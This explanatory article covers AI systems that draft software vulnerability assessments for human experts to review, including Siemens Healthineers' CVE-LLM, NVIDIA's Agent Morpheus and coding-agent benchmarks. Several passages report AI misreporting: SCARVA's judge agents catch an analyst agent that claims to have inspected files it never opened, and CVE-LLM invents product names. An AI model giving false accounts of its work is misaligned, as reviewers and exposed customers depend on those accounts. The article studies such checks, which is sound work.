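# AI vulnerability assessment with human review in product security teams: speed, errors and accountability

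## What a product security team decides about each vulnerability

In AI vulnerability assessment with human review, an AI system drafts a judgement on whether a known software flaw affects a product, and a human expert checks the draft. Some manufacturers have adopted this practice to cope with the number of flaws that researchers and software suppliers now publish. A manufacturer's product security team does this work. The team handles vulnerabilities in the software that customers run, such as the programs inside a hospital scanner. Many companies call it a PSIRT, short for product security incident response team.

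A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to read data, alter it or disable a system. A publicly known flaw normally has an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and people use "CVE" for both the flaw and its entry. Each CVE has its own identifier, such as CVE-2014-0160 for the flaw better known as Heartbleed. Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) note in *SCARVA* that an entry describes the flaw and lists the affected versions, but often omits the exact inputs and running conditions that trigger it.

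Much of the code in a modern product consists of components from outside the company. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of those components, with their versions and suppliers. When a supplier learns of a flaw in its component, it publishes a notification that one or more CVEs affect that component. The product security team then has to work out whether the flaw matters in each product that contains the component. An assessment is the full judgement on one vulnerability in one product. It consists of a status ("affected" or "not affected"), a reason, the severity in that product, and comments.

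Teams also receive reports of new flaws in their company's own code, and must first establish that the reported flaw exists. When a team is notified of a flaw in a third-party component, the flaw is already known, and the team must decide whether and how it affects the product. *CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, Farri and colleagues, 2024), the first of two papers on an AI system at the medical device manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, covers only flaws in third-party components.

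### One notification, from supplier to customer

A second paper titled *CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues, 2025) divides vulnerability handling into detection, evaluation (meaning assessment) and mitigation. It also includes a real case from the company's files, with the product's name removed.

The supplier handles detection. The notification in this case concerned CVE-2022-43456, a vulnerability in Intel's Rapid Storage Technology, which is storage software. Some versions searched for files along a path that an attacker might redirect, so a user who had already logged in could gain higher privileges on the machine. An expert received the notification because the device's component list included Rapid Storage Technology 15.7.x, along with several other Intel drivers and tools.

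The notification came with a severity description in the format of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. CVSS has three groups of metrics:

- Base metrics describe the flaw itself and stay the same wherever the component runs. Here they recorded that an attacker needed local access, a low level of privilege and some action by a user, that the attack was complex, and that success would do serious damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system.
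- Temporal metrics change over time. At this point nobody had shown working attack code, and an official fix existed.
- Environmental metrics adapt the severity to a particular product or setting. They take account of protections already in place and of how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter there.

Suppliers and public databases provide the base and temporal metrics. The manufacturer's experts fill in the environmental metrics, because nobody outside the company knows the product well enough.

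The expert judged that the device kept the vulnerability under control. An attacker would need privileged local access, and a username and password protected the device. The application ran in kiosk mode, which confines the user to a single program, and the device had firewall rules and a whitelist of permitted software. The database stored personal data encrypted and accepted no remote connections. The exploitability score of 0.8 was below the company's threshold. Nearly all of these reasons concern the device, not Intel's software. The same driver in a product without kiosk mode or a whitelist could have led to a different decision, so the team has to assess each product separately.

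The team bases its mitigation on the assessment. The manufacturer may apply a patch from the supplier to its device or add its own protections. If the flaw poses no risk to the product, the manufacturer only needs to tell customers so.

### Why a component match does not settle the question

Scanners can do the first part of this work by comparing an SBOM with vulnerability databases and flagging every component whose version appears in a CVE entry. They cannot establish whether an attacker could exploit the flaw through the finished product.

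Barsch and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum built SCARVA to test how well AI agents judge whether a vulnerability affects an application. They consider an application affected if and only if it meets two conditions. An attacker must control a path from the exposed parts of the application to the vulnerable code, and the program must be able to enter the state that triggers the flaw.

Heartbleed in the web server nginx meets both conditions. Nginx 1.4.7 used the encryption library OpenSSL 1.0.1f, which failed to check the length of a certain message. Anyone who could reach the server's encrypted web address could trigger the flaw by sending such a message. The next OpenSSL release added the check, and updating the library protected the server.

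The database MongoDB shows the opposite outcome. Version 8.2.6 includes a release of the compression library Brotli that has a known flaw, CVE-2020-36846. A scanner would correctly flag this as a match. But MongoDB's default settings allow only snappy, zstd and zlib for compressing network messages, not Brotli. An attacker therefore cannot reach the vulnerable code by sending messages to a server in its default configuration, and Barsch and colleagues class the application as not affected.

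The "not affected" status applies to the product as it ships, but it may not hold if administrators change the list of compression methods, which they can do from the command line or in a configuration file. A team that published this status would do well to name the setting it depends on.

An empirical study of SBOM-based scanners, cited by Barsch and colleagues, traced most false alarms to vulnerable code that the application never calls. Better program analysis removes many of these. One research tool, VulTracer, follows calls from function to function and eliminated 94% of the false positives from npm audit, a checker for JavaScript packages. Tools of this type need orderly package records and a reliable map of which function calls which. They mostly serve ecosystems like those of Java, JavaScript and Python, and largely can't handle C and C++ programs. A map of function calls would not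 have cleared MongoDB either, because the Brotli code is linked into the program and reachable, so a person had to read the configuration.

The two possible answers also require different kinds of proof. An analyst can show that a product is affected by making an attack work, but has no comparable way to show that no attack exists. Barsch and colleagues describe proving non-exploitability as "an unsolvable problem in security". The reliability of a "not affected" status therefore depends on the strength of the evidence for it, such as a fixed version or an unmet precondition.

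Customers often see only the match. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data transfer program curl, describes in a blog post a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company (Stenberg, 2026). The company's scanner had found a vulnerable copy of the curl library in a Windows system folder, and its staff asked him to upgrade the file. He could not, because thousands of Windows applications install their own copy of the library, and only whoever built that copy could safely replace it. He advised the staff to find out which application used it. The maker of that application is also best placed to say whether the flaws affect it.

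### The five outputs at Siemens Healthineers

A manufacturer can publish its answer as a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which gives the status and justification in a format that customers' tools can read. At Siemens Healthineers, status and justification are two of the five things an expert produces for each notification and product.

| Output | Content | Form |
|---|---|---|
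| Status | Whether the product is "affected" or "not affected" | One of two values |
| Justification | The standard reason for a "not affected" status | One value from a fixed list |
| Environmental vector | The CVSS environmental metrics for this product | A set of coded values |
| Internal comment | The problem and the advised solution, or why the product is not affected | Text, mostly under 70 words |
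| Customer comment | A summary of the effect and the solution for customers | Text, mostly under 50 words |

In the 2024 paper, Ghosh and colleagues list the permitted justifications:

- the component is not present in the product;
- the component is present, but without the vulnerable code;
- the product never runs the vulnerable code;
- an attacker cannot control the vulnerable code;
- protections already in the product stop the attack;
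- other.

MongoDB's case best fits the third of these, and the reasons in the Intel case are the kind the fifth covers. The choice affects how someone can check the decision later. An inventory can confirm that a component is absent, but to confirm that existing protections stop an attack, someone has to know those protections and trust that they are still in place at the customer's site.

Ghosh and colleagues report that the company has about 1,700 products, which together use some 152,000 different components, and put the number of assessments at about 1.7 million a month, or roughly a thousand per product. At one minute each, these would occupy about 180 people full time. The figure is better read as the number of assessments that complete manual coverage would require than as the number actually done, because the company's whole archive of expert assessments held about 208,000 when the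 paper appeared.

A medical device can stay on the market and in use for up to 20 years, and the team has to assess new flaws in its components throughout that time. When a vulnerability is reported, the engineer who knew that a certain service was switched off, or why, may have long since changed jobs.

### Why the load grew in 2026

Both papers predate a sharp rise in published vulnerabilities, documented in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) gave a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the year, and by late September experts projected 96,000, according to Greig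 (2026), in *Google*. The security company VulnCheck's count had passed both forecasts by 13 November, when it reached 100,222. CVE.ICU, which keeps a separate count, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*.

AI explains a large part of the increase, though its exact share is uncertain. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools. Google's researchers caution that public data undercount the flaws AI found, because CVE records have no standard way to mark them. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds causes that have little to do with AI: the organisations that assign CVE numbers have been clearing backlogs, more projects publish advisories through the code-hosting site GitHub, and there is more software. Serious vulnerabilities at major organisations have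 increased too. Epoch AI, a research group, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Cisco, and found that June's total was more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

A doubling of CVEs does not necessarily double a given product security team's work, because a flaw creates work only for manufacturers whose products contain the affected component. Greig notes that a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router firmware company Totolink, account for many of this year's disclosures. Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, about one in 431. The team still has to look at the other 430 because it cannot tell from a notification which one attackers will choose.

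Among suppliers, the rise is clearest at curl, whose library is built into a great many other products. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a talk given on 6 October, describes two phases. At first, AI-written reports were confident but worthless. One described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the start of February. Then the quality improved and the volume kept growing. By May, according to a passage from Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026), reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. Each takes hours to days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones. Once the maintainers have confirmed a flaw, they can usually fix it quickly.

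Stenberg considers AI "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 findings that one AI scanner reported in curl. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and acting on the remaining one would have introduced the weakness it described. The scanner therefore found real defects in most cases but misjudged what most of them meant for security. A product security team makes a similar judgement at a later stage, when it decides what a confirmed vulnerability in a component means for a device.

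From 26 October the curl project made all reports of low and medium severity public, partly in the hope that outsiders would share the work. Over 90% of submissions in recent years had ranked below high severity. Stenberg writes that many of the new ones depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and that publishing them as CVEs makes work for "a whole world that has to act on them". The curl release of 14 October fixed 22 vulnerabilities. A manufacturer with the library in 100 products could face 2,200 separate questions from that one release.

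Teams may also have less information for answering those questions. The curl project publishes no CVSS scores and leaves scoring to others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the National Vulnerability Database, added details to nearly 42,000 CVE entries in 2025. NIST (2026) announced in April that it could no longer keep pace with submissions and would concentrate on the most critical CVEs. For the rest, manufacturers may have to gather more of the details themselves.

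### Review before an assessment takes effect

Siemens Healthineers responded to its workload by training a language model on past assessments to draft the five outputs, with an expert to validate the drafts. Ghosh and colleagues described this in 2024 as a "human-in-the-loop" framework. In product security, the term means that a reviewer, a human expert who can accept, correct or reject the draft, examines an assessment before the company acts on the status or a customer receives it. Checking a sample of published assessments some weeks later is a useful audit, but by then a hospital may already have left a device unpatched because of a wrong "not affected" status.

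The term "in the loop" specifies when the review happens, but not how thorough it is. It applies both to a reviewer who accepts a draft at a glance and to one who spends an afternoon reading the source code.

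## How the AI produces an assessment

How closely a reviewer needs to check a draft depends partly on the information that went into it. The three designs described here all use a large language model to write the draft, but they give it very different material. CVE-LLM, the system at Siemens Healthineers, drafts an assessment from patterns in what the company's experts wrote about earlier vulnerabilities. Agent Morpheus, from the chip company NVIDIA, searches a component list and source code for evidence. A general coding agent, the kind of AI system programmers use to write software, can read a product's entire code base.

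### Learning from past assessments

In the 2024 paper, Ghosh and colleagues define the task as a mapping:

(asset, notification) → assessment

An asset is one version of a product. The model receives a text description of the asset and the notification and answers four separate requests about them. One request produces the status and justification together. The other three produce the internal comment, the customer comment and the environmental vector.

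The description names the business unit, the product and its software version. It also includes the text of the notification, the base and temporal CVSS metrics written out in words, and the components that the product and the notification have in common. It contains no source code or design documents.

The team started from MPT-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters that MosaicML released in 2023, and trained it further in two stages.

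The first stage was further pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary documents. For the 2025 version, Ghosh and colleagues used 350,000 vulnerability descriptions: 248,000 public CVE entries and 102,000 from inside the company. They removed web addresses and stray characters and turned CVSS codes into sentences, so that "AV:L" became "Attack Vector is Local". They also added 539 names of components and company software to the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

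The second stage, instruction tuning, used the company's archive of expert assessments. Each assessment supplied four training examples, one per request. About 750,000 examples remained after the team removed incomplete and very long ones. The training corrected the model only for errors in the answer, not for errors in predicting the question. The model therefore learned to write what an expert had written when given the same description.

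This approach suits the company's archive because about 85% of the experts' customer comments follow a template and recur across products for similar notifications. The experts can also mark an assessment as "under investigation", but the team left those cases out of the training data. CVE-LLM therefore drafts "affected" or "not affected" for every notification and cannot leave the question open.

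The 2025 version adds background on how attackers exploit each type of flaw, drawn from two public catalogues. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists general types of software weakness, and Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) lists the methods attackers use to exploit them. The SEPSES database links both to individual CVEs. The system follows the links from a CVE to its weakness type and then to the matching attack patterns, and copies the conditions an attack requires, its typical severity and the usual countermeasures into the description. The countermeasures go only into the request for an internal comment. Because this lookup happens when a notification arrives, the model gets some information about a new flaw without retraining.

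After the model has answered, four fixed rules correct the output:

1. If the status is "not affected", the system produces no environmental vector.
2. If the justification is not on the permitted list, the system changes it to "other".
3. If the justification is "other" and the customer comment is empty, the system copies the internal comment into the customer comment, provided there is one.
4. If the status is "affected", the system removes any justification and makes sure that the vector has the proper CVSS format.

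These rules correct the form of an assessment and remove contradictions, but none of them checks whether the status is right. The third could also cause problems, because internal comments tend to name specific products, components and versions, and Ghosh and colleagues report that the model tends to invent such names. A reviewer should look closely at any customer comment identical to the internal one.

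### The Intel case as a training example

The Intel Rapid Storage Technology case is one of the training examples in the 2025 paper. An expert wrote the answer, so it shows what the team trained the model to produce rather than actual model output.

The input begins with a request for an internal comment, followed by the text of the notification. CAPEC supplies the condition that the attacker must be able to redirect search paths on the machine, and a typical severity of "very high". The suggested countermeasures include monitoring the host's integrity and giving each program as few privileges as possible. The shared components and the CVSS metrics come next.

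The expert's answer is that the device keeps the vulnerability under control. Part of this follows from the input, since the exploitability score of 0.8 comes straight from the metrics. CVSS 3.1 calculates it by multiplying 8.22 by a weight for each of four metrics:

8.22 × 0.55 (local access) × 0.44 (high complexity) × 0.62 (low privileges) × 0.62 (user action required) ≈ 0.76

That rounds to 0.8. But the input doesn't contain the company's threshold for this score. It also doesn't contain the kiosk mode or the device's other protections, which the expert knew about from working with the device. CVE-LLM can only mention these protections if it has learned about them from earlier assessments of the same or similar products.

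A model trained this way can therefore write a convincing account of a device's protections without access to any record of them. If the device still has those protections, the draft saves an expert from typing them out again. But if a later software version removed kiosk mode, the model would probably keep citing it until corrected assessments reached the training data. The reviewer can't tell from the text whether the device still has the protections it describes.

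The example in the 2024 paper relies less on such knowledge. The notification described an image-processing flaw in CoreMedia and WebRTC, but the only matching component in the product was a Debian package called dav1d. The expert replied that the product uses neither CoreMedia nor WebRTC. The input partly supports that answer, because neither name appears among the shared components.

### Which parts of the training matter

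Ghosh and colleagues compared versions of the model with and without the extra pretraining and the CWE and CAPEC material to test what these contributed, a method called ablation. The scores below run from 0 to 1. Scores for the status, justification and vector are micro-F1, which measures how well the model's labels match the experts'. Scores for the comments are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the model's wording appears in the same order in the expert's text.

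| Output | Full version | Without extra pretraining | Without CWE and CAPEC material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Justification | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Internal comment | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Customer comment | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Environmental vector | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Pretraining clearly improved every output, especially the comments. Without it, the model invented more details, wrote vaguer comments and did worse on rare justifications and vector values.

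The CWE and CAPEC material made almost no difference on this test. The gains of 0.01 may have another cause, since the last two columns match the results in the 2024 paper, from when the team had less training data. Ghosh and colleagues do report a significant benefit on new notifications and products after deployment, but show it only in graphs.

The test design may explain the difference. The team split the examples at random, and the 208,000 assessments cover only about 11,000 distinct notifications, or roughly 19 assessments each. For most test questions, the model had probably seen the same notification during training, applied to a different product, and needed little background on the attack. New notifications have no such match, and Ghosh and colleagues found that most errors on them arose because nothing linked them to similar older ones. They also found that notifications with similar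 attack conditions usually received similar answers. The CAPEC text can link new notifications to similar older ones.

The 2024 paper tested several other choices. When the team asked for all outputs in a single request, the status score fell from 0.93 to 0.87. When they requested the status and the justification separately, it fell to 0.85. In the standard format, the model writes the justification before the status, so the reason can influence the status. When the team left out the marker for the end of each answer, the model ran on into irrelevant text and the status score fell to 0.66, the largest drop. Adding training data helped less and less, and results for most outputs had levelled off by 440,000 examples.

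The main gap is design information, which more past assessments would not supply. In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues wrote that because the model lacks this information, a human must first investigate any new CVE that does apply to a product. They expected the largest savings from automatically identifying CVEs that do not apply. In the 2025 paper, they listed source code and official security documentation as material to add in future.

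CVE-LLM is also built on a base model from 2023, which is old for this field. Its scores are evidence of what a small model could learn from one company's archive, and a newer model trained on the same archive might do considerably better.

### Searching for evidence with Agent Morpheus

Ghosh and colleagues also tested retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant material with each question instead of training it on the archive. Using this technique, a larger model, Llama3-70B, did far worse than CVE-LLM on their data. NVIDIA's system is still based on retrieval-augmented generation, but combines it with a plan of investigation and a set of tools.

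NVIDIA designed Agent Morpheus for software containers, which package a program with the libraries and settings it needs so that it runs the same way on different machines. According to NVIDIA's *Applying Generative AI for CVE Analysis at an Enterprise Scale*, the process starts when someone uploads a container to the company's registry. An ordinary scanner lists the CVEs that may affect the container. For each CVE, Agent Morpheus collects information from vulnerability databases and other security sources, then works through four stages. Each stage has its own version of the Llama3 model, and NVIDIA gave the first three extra training for their tasks.

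In the first stage, a model writes a checklist for the CVE. ZeMicheal, Chen and colleagues, in *LLM agents for vulnerability identification and verification of CVEs*, a paper that the NVIDIA team presented in October 2024, give an example for CVE-2021-41496. This flaw in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, let attackers crash a program by passing it an array with negative values. The checklist had four items:

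- find out which version of NumPy the container has, and whether it is older than 1.19;
- look in the application's code for places that copy data without checking its size;
- determine whether the application handles untrusted input that could trigger the flaw;
- look for existing protections against this type of attack.

In the second stage, an agent works through the checklist. An agent is a language model that can call other programs and use their results to decide on its next step. This one has five tools: a web search, a lookup in the SBOM, a search for similar source code, a search of the documentation and a version comparison.

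The published log for the NumPy case covers the first item. The agent looked up NumPy in the SBOM, found version 1.22.2 and wrote that this version was not vulnerable. It then ran the version comparison to confirm this, and the tool returned "False". The agent concluded that the container was not vulnerable to this CVE.

The comparison tool exists because the model made mistakes with version numbers. Version 1.9.1 comes before version 1.10, but read as decimals, 1.9 is larger than 1.10. Such an error can reverse a status, since many assessments depend on whether the installed version is older than the one containing the fix. The tool is an ordinary program that gets the order right whenever the agent calls it with the right numbers. Llama3-8B, the smallest model ZeMicheal and colleagues tested, sometimes didn't call it. In the NumPy log, the agent entered 1.22 as well as 1.19, although the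 quoted description mentions only versions before 1.19. The answer was still right because 1.22.2 is later than both.

In the third stage, a model condenses the findings into a short paragraph. In the fourth, another model uses the paragraph to assign a VEX label, which is either "vulnerable" or one of ten reasons the container is not exploitable. A human analyst then reviews the result.

The whole process takes about 41 model queries per CVE, so a container with 20 CVEs would need more than 800. Many of these queries probably come from the agent, which has to query the model again after each tool result.

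A reviewer can follow this work more easily than a CVE-LLM draft, because each finding comes from a particular search that the reviewer can repeat. NVIDIA gives the example of a flaw in a Java file inside a container that has no Java runtime, the program needed to run such files. The checklist includes a search for the runtime, the agent finds none, and the system concludes that an attacker cannot exploit the flaw there.

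However, a question missing from the checklist may never be answered, and the checklist varies. ZeMicheal and colleagues generated 18 checklists for each of six vulnerabilities and got between 6 and 14 different versions per vulnerability, though most were similar.

The sources also have gaps. An SBOM made when the software is built does not record which components or code paths actually run, as *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) points out. A search for similar code finds passages that resemble the query, but it does not trace how data from a network message passes through several functions to the vulnerable one. ZeMicheal and colleagues left tracing execution paths to future work. Their system also did not run commands in the container or examine the machine hosting it.

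### Newer versions from NVIDIA and Red Hat

NVIDIA has since rebuilt the workflow. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Analysis for Container Security*, updated in April 2026, describes four agents that research the CVE, examine the container, judge exploitability and assign the VEX label. The main model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, nearly 80 times as many as MPT-7B.

The new version unpacks the container and inspects the files inside it, so it no longer depends on an SBOM that may be incomplete. It can list installed packages, examine compiled programs and check security settings. Before the model reasons about exploitability, fixed checks establish whether the package is present and its version is vulnerable. They also look for backports. A Linux distribution often adds a security fix to an older package version without moving to the new release, and a simple version comparison then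 reports a flaw that is no longer there. If these checks show that the CVE clearly does not apply, the analysis stops. Otherwise the model examines whether an attacker's data could reach the vulnerable code.

The final agent follows a fixed order of questions to choose the label and records each decision. If the analysis is incomplete, it assigns the status "unknown", an option that CVE-LLM does not have. NVIDIA also offers a "relaxed" mode, in which the agent favours reasons such as unreachable code over the label "vulnerable". This mode produces fewer alarms but raises the risk of a wrong "not affected" label, so reviewers should know which mode produced a draft.

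Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has built a feature called exploit intelligence on NVIDIA's tools. It keeps the checklist and the agent and adds code-analysis tools that look for particular functions and trace the relationships between them. These tools address the gap left by ZeMicheal and colleagues. According to *Chapter 13. System components* in Red Hat's product documentation, users can point the system to the exact version of the source code, and its reports show the checklist and the reasoning alongside the label.

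Red Hat overstates the result when it calls it a definitive answer on whether the vulnerable function can run in the application. In a case like MongoDB's, the status depends on a default setting, which tracing function calls does not reveal. The agent also gathers evidence about configuration, which could settle such a case, but only if the checklist includes the right setting. When the system classifies an alert as false, it automatically generates a VEX file, which another Red Hat product uses to silence the alert.

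### Reading the whole code base

Coding agents need no special workflow to produce an assessment. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 75 real cases from open-source projects in Go, Python and Java. The team, from Purdue University and Red Hat, gave each agent the project's source code and a CVE identifier, but no description of the flaw, list of relevant files or map of function calls. The agent had to look up the vulnerability online and find the relevant code itself.

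The median case has about 273,000 lines of code in more than 2,600 files. The projects are too large to read from start to finish, so an agent has to search for the library, find where the project uses it and follow the code from there. GPT-5.5, which determined the status most accurately, processed an average of about 700,000 tokens per case, whereas CVE-LLM's training examples contained at most 1,024 tokens each.

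The instructions list 12 categories in a fixed order, and the agent must choose the first that applies. The agent first checks whether the CVE concerns the named package, then whether the vulnerable code is present and whether the program ever runs it. Next, it checks whether an attack needs a setting, an extra component or an environment that the project lacks, and then whether any protections stop the attack. "Uncertain" is the second-to-last category. The agent may answer "vulnerable" only if the code is present, the project calls it, an attacker can reach it and no protection prevents the attack.

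The instructions include a sample answer about Pillow, an image library for Python. A flaw affected one function, `ImageMath.eval`, in versions before 10.3.0. The project used version 9.5.0, so the vulnerable code was present. A search of the project's own code found no mention of `ImageMath`. The only calls to Pillow opened images and made thumbnails, both in one file. The answer was therefore "code not reachable", with the file name and line numbers as evidence.

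A reviewer could check this in minutes by repeating the search and opening the file. The search alone is not complete proof, because a program can assemble a function's name while it runs, and another library in the project might call the function. Shi and colleagues' definition of "code not reachable" requires a check for indirect calls that use names assembled at run time.

The fixed order gives each case a single label, but it can hide information that customers need. If the default settings keep the program from reaching the vulnerable code, the correct label under these rules is "code not reachable", even though another setting would make it reachable. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that both explanations can be true. For a product like MongoDB, the setting could then appear only in the written reasoning.

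In VEX-Bench the agents work only from files and are instructed not to assume anything about the running program that the source code does not support. Shi and colleagues note that the results therefore describe the project under its documented or default conditions and may not hold for every real installation.

The agents also describe their own work, but the benchmark does not check those descriptions. SCARVA adds such a check. Barsch and colleagues give an "analyst" agent the source code of the application and the library, and let it build the software and run commands. The system records every file it opens, every command and every web request. One or more "judge" agents then compare the analyst's claims with this record, so they can detect when the analyst claims to have inspected a file it never opened.

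The judges have no access to the source code beyond the passages in the analyst's material, so that they examine the evidence instead of repeating the analysis. They score ten aspects of the work from zero to two, including whether the analyst looked at the right version and whether the evidence supports the status. The analyst then uses their reports to make a second attempt. SCARVA also allows a third status, "potentially affected", for cases with insufficient evidence. The manufacturer still has to decide how to treat those cases, and Barsch and colleagues count them as affected in their main results.

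### The same cases under each design

The table compares the three designs as first published or tested, without NVIDIA's and Red Hat's later additions.

| Information | CVE-LLM | Agent Morpheus (2024) | Coding agent in VEX-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past expert assessments | The basis of its training | Analysts' corrections, used for further training | None |
| Details of the flaw | Notification, CVSS metrics, CAPEC text | Vulnerability databases and web search | Web search |
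| Product's components | Only those shared with the notification | Full SBOM | Dependency files and bundled code |
| Product's source code | None | Passages found by search | All of it |
| Protections around the product | Whatever past assessments mentioned | Whatever the code or documentation mentions | Whatever the repository contains |

A coding agent looks like the strongest design for open-source software such as MongoDB. It could find the file that lists the default compression methods and determine that Brotli is not among them. Agent Morpheus could find the same file if its checklist included compression settings. CVE-LLM would have to rely on something similar that an expert had already written.

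The Intel case is harder for a coding agent. Intel distributes the storage driver without its source code, so the agent could not read the vulnerable part. Kiosk mode, firewall rules and whitelists are often part of a device's configuration and may not be in the source repository. An agent that found no trace of them might reasonably answer "affected" where the expert decided that the risk was under control. CVE-LLM might produce the expert's answer, but only by repeating what someone had once written about the device.

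A manufacturer could give a coding agent the device's source code, configuration files, security documentation and relevant past assessments. The agent could then check an old claim about kiosk mode against the current configuration. Neither VEX-Bench nor SCARVA tested this combination, and both used open-source software, whose code anyone can obtain. Medical devices also contain components that the manufacturer receives only as compiled programs, and for those the team still depends on what the supplier discloses.

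## How expert review is built around the AI

Siemens Healthineers brought CVE-LLM into use in two steps. For the 2024 paper, Ghosh and colleagues ran it for two months on new products and new vulnerabilities, and compared its drafts with about 2,000 assessments by the company's experts. At that point, they said they intended to have experts review the drafts. By the 2025 paper, the system was in regular use, experts were validating its drafts, and the comparison covered 10,000 expert assessments. The model was trained on data up to April and had been running since May.

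Live work is a harder test than the random split of the archive because it includes unfamiliar notifications. But Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether the experts reached their conclusions before or after seeing the drafts. If they saw the drafts first, part of the agreement may only show that they accepted what they were given. Another manufacturer could avoid this doubt by hiding the drafts during its trial until the experts have recorded their assessments.

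### Daily drafts at Siemens Healthineers

In regular use, the system runs once a day on a single graphics processor, using new notifications and the current software versions of the company's products. According to Ghosh and colleagues, it drafts an assessment for every product that uses an affected component. It also drafts one for every past notification that applies to a product, so a new software version can bring old vulnerabilities back for review.

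The system stores the drafts in a database. Experts work in the Cybersecurity Management System, where the company keeps its assessments. They can fill in the fields from the draft with one command, revise the text, or do both. They then look into mitigation and decide what to tell customers. The company archives the corrected assessments for the next round of training.

At about one second per assessment, the processor could draft the company's 1.7 million monthly assessments in about 20 days. The experts could not read that many, so review is now the bottleneck, and the order in which they read the drafts matters a great deal.

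### "Affected" drafts come first

Experts at Siemens Healthineers prioritize drafts with the status "affected". In these cases, a customer may need a patch or a warning, so a delay could do the most harm if the draft is right.

According to the 2024 paper, the AI helps most with CVEs that do not apply, while new ones that do apply "need a first time human investigation". Under the rule, experts therefore start with the drafts that save them the least work. Most of the saving has to come from the "not affected" drafts, which is possible only if experts can review them quickly.

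The sorting also relies on the status the model drafts, because nobody knows whether a new CVE applies to a product until someone has investigated it. If the model wrongly drafts "not affected", the case joins the lower-priority group, although Ghosh and colleagues want a human to investigate such cases first. Customers could remain exposed while the case waits for review.

"Affected first" means that the experts review the "affected" drafts before the others, but they are still supposed to validate the others. Neither paper gives a deadline for doing so. If drafts arrive faster than the experts can review them, the backlog will consist mainly of "not affected" drafts.

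A wrong "not affected" status also has fewer chances to be corrected after review than a wrong "affected" status, because it usually closes the case. An "affected" status requires someone to find a fix or add a protection, and that person may discover that the product was never at risk. This difference is a reason to review "not affected" statuses carefully even if they come second.

### Two reviewers at NVIDIA

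NVIDIA's process for Agent Morpheus adds another person and ties the review to publication. NVIDIA describes the steps after the AI has finished with a container:

1. The summary and proposed label for each CVE appear on a security analyst's dashboard. The analyst reads them alongside the original scan report and makes a final recommendation.
2. A colleague reviews the recommendation and returns it to the analyst if it needs changes.
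3. After this peer review, NVIDIA publishes the VEX document and distributes it with the container.
4. The analyst's changes to the summaries, and any exemptions from patching, go into a new training dataset.

An exemption lets the container ship without a patch for a particular CVE. NVIDIA considers exemptions necessary because a fixed version may not exist yet or may break other software in the container.

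The published VEX document therefore depends on two people's judgement, but how much the second person adds depends on what they examine. If the AI's checklist left out an important setting, the analyst may not notice, and a colleague who reads only the summary and the recommendation will probably miss it too. The colleague's check would be more independent if they repeated one of the agent's searches or looked for something the agent hadn't investigated.

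NVIDIA reviews one container at a time, whereas Siemens Healthineers reviews one notification in one product. An NVIDIA analyst sees all of a container's CVEs together and can notice if two summaries describe the same software differently. An expert who follows one notification through many products can more easily spot the product that needs a different answer.

### Who approves at other manufacturers

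Among other manufacturers that have described AI systems for related decisions, Novanta is the closest to Siemens Healthineers in its market. It is a technology company whose Advanced Surgery business works under medical device regulation. Novanta's *How AI Is Helping Accelerate Cybersecurity Vulnerability Triage* (2026) describes an assistant, built on Claude Opus 4.6, for vulnerabilities published without an official severity score. These may become more common now that NIST adds details to fewer CVE entries, and Novanta's team had a backlog of 769. For each vulnerability, the assistant proposes a score with a rationale, references, an analysis of exploitability and comparable cases. An engineer must review every result that is rated critical or high or has lower confidence. The remaining results may take effect without review.

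Elastic, which makes search and data analysis software, uses AI to draft public advisories about vulnerabilities in its own products, including those that come from outside components. McCann, in *From vulnerability report to CVE draft in minutes*, gives the most detailed account of what a reviewer does. The AI writes the advisory and a separate explanation of its choices. A product security reviewer then

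- compares the chosen weakness type and attack pattern with the official catalogues;
- challenges any part of the severity score that does not follow from the original report;
- looks for details that would help an attacker, and for missing information that customers need.

The engineering team that owns the product verifies which configurations the flaw affects and whether the suggested workaround works. The reviewer's team and the engineering team must both approve the final severity score. The engineers supply knowledge that CVE-LLM lacks, since McCann notes that only they have "ground truth" on the product's default settings.

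Elastic also instructs its agent to always produce a complete draft and never ask questions, so some of the draft may rest on the agent's best guess. The separate explanation can show the reviewer which parts the original report supports.

At the business software company Salesforce, an AI agent judges whether each report from an outside researcher describes a real problem or expected behaviour, and drafts a response. Salesforce says its engineers keep authority over the final decision.

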